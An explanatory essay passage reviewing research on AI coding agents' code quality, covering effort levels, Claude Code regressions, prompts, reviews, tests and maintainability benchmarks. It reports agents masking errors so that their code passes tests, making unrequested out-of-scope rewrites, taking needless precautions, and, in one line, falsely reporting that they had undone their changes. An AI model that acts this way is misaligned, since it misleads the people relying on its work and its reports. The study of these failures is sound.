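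Latitude, a software company, tested Opus 5 at five effort levels and found no drop at the top. When the agent could run the tests, it fixed the bugs in all 18 runs at every level, so maximum effort cost 1.9 times as much as low effort for the same result. Latitude then hid the tests and gave the agent 13 attempts per level at a single bug:

| Effort | Bug fixed, tests hidden |
|---|---|
| Low | 0 of 13 |
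| Medium | 0 of 13 |
| High | 1 of 13 |
| Extra high | 3 of 13 |
| Maximum | 8 of 13 |

The bug was in a function that should run a piece of code only the first time an event occurs, but ran it twice if that code triggered the event again. A five-line guard fixes it. The failed runs diagnosed the problem correctly, but then rewrote the part of the program that distributes events and changed what one of its functions returned. The successful runs reread the small function, added the guard and changed nothing else.

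Unnecessary changes were therefore the main problem in both tests, but greater effort caused them in one and prevented them in the other. Latitude attributes this to its prompt, which told the agent to change as little as possible, and says that greater effort makes a model follow its instructions more closely. This explanation fits what happened when Anthropic added a similar instruction, but Latitude hadn't tested it, and a single bug is a weak basis for a general rule.

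### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product. The models had not changed, and programmers who used them directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| Change | In effect | Models affected | What users noticed |
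|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent work |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, lowering the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits for most tasks. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most stayed on the default. After further complaints, Anthropic reversed the change.

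The second change had a bug. Claude Code normally keeps a model's earlier reasoning in the session so that the model can refer to it later. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming it cheaper. Instead, Claude Code deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. For example, an agent might work out that two date formats in a file were deliberate, then a few steps later have no record of why it had left them alone. The deletions also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored copies of the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

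This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which tests are unlikely to include by chance. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One, a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff were testing the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

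The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

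A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a change reduces an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 2,900 runs of each version, by a standard calculation. Anthropic also faced overlapping problems that affected different users on different dates, and at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in feedback.

Anthropic now plans to test every system prompt change on a broad set of tasks for each model, introduce riskier changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version. The episode also complicates comparisons of model generations based on users' impressions. Someone who thought in late March that Opus 4.6 had deteriorated had noticed a real decline in the product that the model did not cause.

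### Instructions to fail visibly

The cheapest thing a user can try is a written instruction. One against error masking might read:

> If a call fails or a value is missing, raise an error that names what failed. Return a default value only where the task asks for one.

An assistant that followed this instruction would not write an order lookup that returns a price of zero during an outage. Published tests of such an instruction are hard to find, but similar instructions have helped. Anthropic's sentence about scope worked on most of the affected tasks, and Luo and colleagues found that agents took far fewer needless precautions when told how much checking to do.

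General requests for good code do much worse. Kadam, whose review also includes new experiments, found that asking for quality in a single attempt made analyzers report more maintainability problems for every model tested, while complexity and model graders' ratings barely changed. This is perhaps because "stay within the task" rules out particular edits, while "write maintainable code" can just as easily prompt a model to add another layer of checks.

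Instructions also leave some failures in place. If one cuts the share of changes that hide errors from 10% to 2%, the chance that 20 changes contain none rises from 12% to 67%, a big improvement but still well short of 90%. Some rules will fail outright, as the ban on modifying existing code did, and every added line can have side effects, as Anthropic's word limit did. A fair test of the instruction above would run an agent with and without it on tasks where a call is certain to fail, including some where a default is the right answer.

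### A second pass over the code

A user can also have a model review and revise its own code, or give the job to a second model. To raise the rate of acceptable changes from 95% to 99.5%, the review has to repair nine bad changes in ten and leave the good ones intact. If it also spoils one good change in 100, the rate is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.9855,

and the chance of 20 acceptable changes falls from 90% to about 75%. The better the first draft, the more a careless review costs.

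Reviewing takes extra computation, so Kadam compared it with using the same computation for best-of-*n* sampling. In this method, a model writes *n* solutions and a program picks one, in this case mainly by analyzers' scores. Kadam ran ten techniques on four models and gave each technique the same number of model calls (four, eight or 16). Best-of-*n* did as well as or better than self-revision, a separate reviewer, planning, quality instructions and retrieval of reference material in at least 13 of every 16 comparisons. These comparisons used only measures that the selection program did not optimize, such as complexity, graders' ratings and security tests. Much of the benefit that earlier researchers attributed to reviewing therefore seems to come from the extra attempts.

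Kadam then tried 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. On its main target, each technique's result compared with the alternatives as follows:

| Comparison | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Better than a single attempt | 51 of 66 |
| Clearly better than best-of-*n* | 1 of 66 |
| Worse than best-of-*n* | 22 of 66 |

With 66 comparisons at the usual 95% level, luck alone would produce one or two clear wins.

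Some techniques also seemed to break working code. On the two models that did best unaided, almost all the techniques lowered the pass rate on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems with extra tests. But on problems from programming contests held after the models were trained, none of the techniques measurably changed correctness. Kadam concludes that much of the loss is specific to HumanEval+, which was probably in the models' training data. If a model reproduces a correct answer from its training data, revising that answer can hardly improve it.

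Best-of-*n* can only select for what the picking program detects. For the school canteen's allergen page, the honest version passes its test 80% of the time and the version that hides errors always passes. If a model writes each version half the time and the program picks at random among the solutions that pass, 56% of its picks will hide errors. On the two Gemma models, drawing more samples reduced correctness on hidden tests.

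A second pass may do better when the reviewer has information the author lacked. After fixing the bug that deleted old reasoning, Anthropic had two models review the code changes that introduced it. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant codebases, while Opus 4.6 did not find it. This is only one bug, and Anthropic already knew it was there.

### Automated checks

Automated checks differ from instructions in that an agent cannot overlook them, provided that it can't edit them either. A rule in a linter will reject every explicit `any`, whichever way the sampling falls. The ban on changing existing code would also have been easy to check:

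```bash
git diff --numstat main | awk '$2 != 0 { print "Existing lines changed in " $3; bad = 1 }
                               END { exit bad }'
```

The first command counts the lines in each file that differ from the project's main version. The second stops with an error if any existing line is missing or altered. A check like this would also show when an agent had falsely reported undoing its changes, because it reads the files rather than the agent's summary.

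When a check failed, one technique in Kadam's experiments sent the analyzers' warnings back to the model so it could revise its code. This clearly beat best-of-*n* only on the number of warnings, as did training with quality rewards, and a model grader rated the resulting code lower for all four models. It also lowered HumanEval+ scores by up to 9.94 percentage points, even though the revised code had to keep passing the public tests. Analyzers are probably more useful for blocking a few specific faults than for giving the model a score to improve.

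Feedback from tests has worked better. Opus 5 solved Latitude's tasks at its lowest effort level when it had tests to run, although nearly every model could solve those tasks. Models might also have fixed some of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected if they had received feedback. In the Rails benchmark, however, Kryukov and Petrov found no relation between how often a model ran the test suite and whether it succeeded. GLM 5.3 ran the suite about 20 times per attempt, while most models ran it three to six times.

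A different test can add a great deal. Kadam reports that on SusVibes, a benchmark of realistic programming tasks, leading agents wrote working but insecure code about four times in ten, which tests of ordinary behaviour will not reveal. Silent failures also need tests of their own, which cause a failure on purpose. For the order lookup, assuming it is in a file called `shop.py`, such a test could be:

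```python
import pytest
import shop

def test_outage_is_visible(monkeypatch):
    def database_down(order_id):
        raise ConnectionError("database is down")

    monkeypatch.setattr(shop, "fetch_order", database_down)
    with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
        shop.price("A17")
```

The test replaces the database call with one that always fails, then checks that the error reaches the caller. The version that returns zero fails this test every time, whichever model, prompt or effort level produced it. Somebody still has to anticipate the outage, and the test covers only this one function.

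## What poor code that passes its tests costs later

A test can catch an order lookup that hides an outage, but not a function that is too long or two helpers that do the same job. The usual concern about faults of the second kind is that they create technical debt, meaning extra work whenever someone changes the program later. One can fairly object that these faults are matters of taste, since the code works, customers never see it, and no person has to read it if agents make all the later changes. Researchers can check whether such faults make later changes harder by having agents make those changes and counting how often they succeed.

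### The same change on human and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran this test with a method they call CodeThread. It turns a benchmark task, such as fixing a bug in a real project, into a chain of two pull requests. The researchers delete the bodies of some of the project's functions, and an agent rewrites them from a description. The new code has to pass the project's existing tests but still fail the tests for the original task, so that task still remains to be done. An agent then attempts it twice with the same model, instructions and tests, once starting from the agent-written code and once from the human developers' code.

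The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the second step started from agent code instead of human code. It covers the tasks that all four models reached.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
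| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Every difference on SWE-bench Multilingual amounts to a single task, and one task on FeatBench is worth about six points, so only the other two benchmarks provide much evidence. On those two, three of the four models did clearly worse on agent code, while GPT-5 hardly changed. The average loss across the models was 4.1 points for bug fixes and 8.2 points for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

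Across all chains, including those that only some models reached, the same change had different outcomes on agent code and human code in 454 cases. It failed only on agent code in 292 of these (64.3%) and only on human code in the other 162. Each agent had a single attempt, so luck alone would produce many differences in both directions. Starting from agent code led to a net loss of 130 successes in about 2,500 pairs, or roughly five percentage points. That loss is modest, but it comes from one earlier step, and a real project has hundreds of steps.

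### Why the later changes failed

Patel and colleagues found that none of four standard measures of tidiness, calculated on the first step for both versions, helped predict which version the later change would fail on. The measures were the number of paths through the code, how deeply it nests, the number and variety of its symbols, and its number of statements. If untidy code caused the failures, these measures should have predicted them.

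What did help was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its input or handles errors. Such a change multiplied the odds that only the human version would succeed by 1.83 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). Here is an invented example:

```python
def exchange_rate(currency):          # human version
    return RATES[currency]

def exchange_rate(currency):          # agent version
    return RATES.get(currency, 1.0)
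```

The existing tests only ask for currencies that are in the table, so both versions pass. The later task is to get missing rates from a bank:

```python
def to_dollars(amount, currency):
    try:
        rate = exchange_rate(currency)
    except KeyError:
        rate = ask_bank(currency)
    return amount * rate
```

Suppose yen are missing from the table and the bank's rate is 0.0065. The human version converts 5,000 yen to $32.50. In the agent version, the lookup never raises an error, so the bank's rate is never requested and 5,000 yen become $5,000. An agent can avoid this mistake by reading `exchange_rate` carefully, but that gives it one more thing to notice.

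The real cases are similar. In a Go program, the human code stored the latest heartbeat (a signal that a service is still running) when there was no error, while the agent's code returned without storing it. After the next change, the program displayed an empty date. In a TypeScript program, an agent gave a menu option a `disabled` property that the original lacked, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog. The follow-up change copied the property to a new option, and all nine tests for that change failed.

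These cases suggest that the objection about taste is partly right. Long or tangled code did not measurably hurt the next change, but behaviour that the tests did not check did. The cases also show that the two versions behaved differently from the start, although both passed the same tests. CodeThread therefore partly measures hidden differences in behaviour rather than how hard the code is to modify.

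The explanation is also incomplete. Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 chains in which the agent's first step differed meaningfully from the human code and only the human version led to success. The model attributed the later failure to that difference in 20.6% of the chains and to some other reason, which the researchers did not identify, in 74.4%.

The human code had some advantages, too. The developers wrote the later tests with their own code in mind, and the models may have seen that code in training. The method also discards any first step that already solved the later task, which may remove some of the agents' better work. No humans attempted the second step, so the results don't show how hard agent code is for people to change. The models are also old by now, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025.

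### Agents that extend their own programs

Two steps are too few to show whether problems build up. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents write a program from scratch and then extend it between two and seven times. Its 36 problems have a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, agents build a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent that scattered its Python rules across the program at the start has to untangle them repeatedly.

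The instructions describe only the program's external behavior, and the agent never sees the tests. At each checkpoint, the agent gets its earlier code but not its earlier conversation. It solves a checkpoint if its program passes the new tests and all the old ones.

Sebastian's two measures of sloppiness, verbosity and erosion, come from this benchmark. Verbosity measures duplicated lines and needless ones, which are detected with 137 patterns. Erosion measures how much of the code's complexity is concentrated in large, tangled functions. Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had grown to 240 lines, with a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

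For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 human-maintained Python projects. Verbosity averaged 0.19 in these projects, against 0.44 for the agents, and erosion averaged 0.34, against 0.68. Popular projects scored about the same as hobby projects. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects, so some decline is normal.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents. Their programs are new and small, and in a small program one big function can hold most of the complexity. The agents were also told only to solve the problem. They weren't asked for clean code, and no one reviewed their work.

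Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the leaderboard that accompanies the benchmark, includes newer models:

| Model | Effort | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 | $2.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 | $2.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
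| GPT-5.2-Codex | High | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 | $0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 | $1.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |

Verbosity has fallen a lot, and code from GPT-6 Astra at extra-high effort is now less verbose than the average human project. Erosion shows no such trend, and GPT-6 Sol has the worst erosion score in the table. More effort made code from Opus 5.5 and Astra much cleaner, but at three to four times the cost. The leaderboard page lists more patterns of wasteful code than the paper does, yet its scores for older models match the paper's, so the newer runs may have been scored under different rules.

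The share of programs that pass the main tests for a new checkpoint falls from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubles. The erosion may contribute to both changes, but the later features may also be harder, and there is more code to read by then.

An experiment with prompts gives some evidence that erosion is not a major cause of later failures. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models a list of bad habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, but it solved 9.2% of checkpoints instead of 14.8%. GPT-5.4 also solved slightly fewer, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved the same number. If erosion were a major cause of later failures, halving it should have helped at least a little. Perhaps the benefit takes more than eight checkpoints to appear, or the extra instructions made the models less likely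 to write correct code. SlopCodeBench shows convincingly that agents' programs get messier, but it does not show that the mess makes their next change fail.

### The limits of structural scores

A structural score can also reward code for doing very little. Arefin (2026), in *Beyond Pass Rate*, tested nine openly available models on 2,707 programming puzzles in 12 languages. Stable-Code 3B, the weakest, got 0.7% of the work right and had the best structural score:

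| Model | Correct | Structural score (0 to 1) | Passes linter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Coder 9B | 23.6% | 0.519 | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 22.2% | 0.490 | 49.3% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 0.476 | 79.9% |
| Stable-Code 3B | 0.7% | 0.588 | 83.2% |

A short function that returns the wrong answer looks tidy because it has few paths and little nesting. A correct solution to a hard puzzle often needs more of both. The linter and the structural score rank different code as cleanest. Similarly, in SWE-CI, the models' code mostly scored better than human code on Pylint but worse on the maintainability index.

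All nine models are small and old, and the pattern does not hold among current ones. Kadam found that across 13 current models, maintainability rose with capability but speed did not. Structural scores are probably most useful for comparing programs that do the same job equally well. Even then, CodeThread's results give reason to doubt that a better score predicts easier maintenance.

### AI-written code in real projects

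Benchmarks leave out much of what happens in real projects, where people edit an agent's code before accepting it and may fix it later. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified AI-generated code by searching for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched each piece with human code of similar length from the same project, written before the project's first known use of AI.

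The two kinds of code differed little or not at all on most of the 77 measures. The AI code had fewer duplicated lines (14.3% compared with 27.6%). A security scanner also raised fewer alerts about it overall, though a larger share of those alerts concerned exception handling.

In the first week after a commit, AI code needed about as much follow-up as human code. By 30 and 90 days, it had undergone more changes, by more people, and took longer to stabilize. A minority of commits accounted for most of the extra work. A team that judged its agents by the first week would miss this extra work.

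However, Mao and colleagues chose the human code from periods when each project's size was stable, and code from such periods probably changes less, whoever wrote it. Later changes can be improvements as well as repairs. People who label their code as AI-written may not be typical of those who use AI to write code.

Other evidence suggests that agents' code causes no extra trouble later. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. It also looked at which commits came just before human bug fixes in the same file. All three agents in the comparison made a smaller share of those commits than their share of all commits would predict. But the comparison counts only fixes by humans, and a developer who uses an agent to write code is likely to have it fix the bugs too. Reverting is also rare and drastic,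 and few people would do it over a duplicated helper function.

Liu and colleagues tracked 464,900 individual issues introduced by AI-written commits and found that 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months. Developers therefore seem to remove most issues early, sometimes by deleting the whole file, and leave the rest.

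The most common issue, at 14.9% of all issues in Python, was a catch-all exception handler, the construct behind most of the error masking described earlier. In one project such a handler silently ignored failures to load saved data, and a developer fixed it within hours. In another, an agent used an undefined variable, and the bug lasted 42 days. The study has no human baseline, because nobody can be sure which unlabelled commits people wrote without AI, so it cannot show whether these faults last longer than human ones.

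### Trends after adoption

Changes across a whole project may be more informative than any single commit. Kadam cites a study of GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, and Liu and colleagues put the number of projects at 807. Like Hua's study of Fable 5, the study subtracts the comparison group's change from the adopters' change.

The adopters' development sped up a great deal, but only for a while. Code analyzer warnings and code complexity rose substantially and stayed up. This is better evidence of a cause than most field data, though a team that adopts an agent may be about to change in other ways. The study came out in late 2025, so it doesn't cover the models of 2026. Its findings are compatible with the small differences that Mao and colleagues found, because a project can become more complex by gaining more code of the same kind.

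GitClear's figures circulate more widely. The company sells software that measures programming teams' work, so it benefits when managers worry about code quality. Its analysis of changed lines shows that the share of copied code is rising and the share of moved code, which it treats as a sign of refactoring, is falling. Kadam classes the analysis as grey literature and gives it less weight than research papers.

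This trend cannot establish that AI is the cause. Over the same years, the number of programmers, the languages they use and the mix of projects in GitClear's data could all have changed. The shares can also mislead because they depend on the total number of lines changed. If a team moves 100 of the 1,000 lines it changes in a month, the share is 10%. If an agent then doubles the total to 2,000 and the team still moves 100, the share falls to 5%, although the team refactors as much as before.

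SlopCodeBench made a similar comparison in its human projects and found only a slight shift. Among 321 projects with enough commits before and after January 2024, when AI assistance was becoming common, median erosion rose by 0.014 and median verbosity by 0.002. Duplication may have increased elsewhere, and GitClear's readers tend to assume AI is the cause, but that needs separate evidence because Mao and colleagues found less duplication in AI code.

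### Leaving the cleanup to better models

One could argue that the cost of poor code is shrinking, because next year's model may tidy up this year's code for a few dollars. In that case, paying for clean code now would be a waste.

Some evidence supports this. In Liu and colleagues' data, AI-written commits already fix slightly more code smells (signs of poor design) than they introduce, 439,817 compared with 432,748. In Every's test, Claude Fable 5 simplified a tangled program about as well as senior engineers did. The cost per solved checkpoint on Snorkel AI's leaderboard has also fallen, from about $28 with Claude Opus 4.5 ($2.53 divided by 9.2%) to about $7 with Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort.

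The same commits added more correctness and security issues than they fixed, including about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. This fits what happened in CodeThread. A model can safely merge two duplicate helpers because the code shows both the problem and the fix. `RATES.get(currency, 1.0)` is harder to fix because the line doesn't show whether anyone meant unknown currencies to count as dollars. A careful refactoring preserves the program's behaviour, so it would keep the wrong rate. To correct it, the model needs a test, a specification or a person who remembers what the function was for.

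Direct evidence on whether to leave poor code for a newer model to clean up is hard to find. An experiment could take the programs that older models left at the second-to-last checkpoint of SlopCodeBench and give a newer model a fixed budget to clean up half of them. Another agent would then attempt the last checkpoint on all of them. If the cleaned programs succeeded more often, by enough to justify the cleanup, waiting would be a sensible policy for untidy code. Waiting would still be a poor policy for silent failures, because repairing the currency lookup next year would not reverse payments already sent at the wrong rate.
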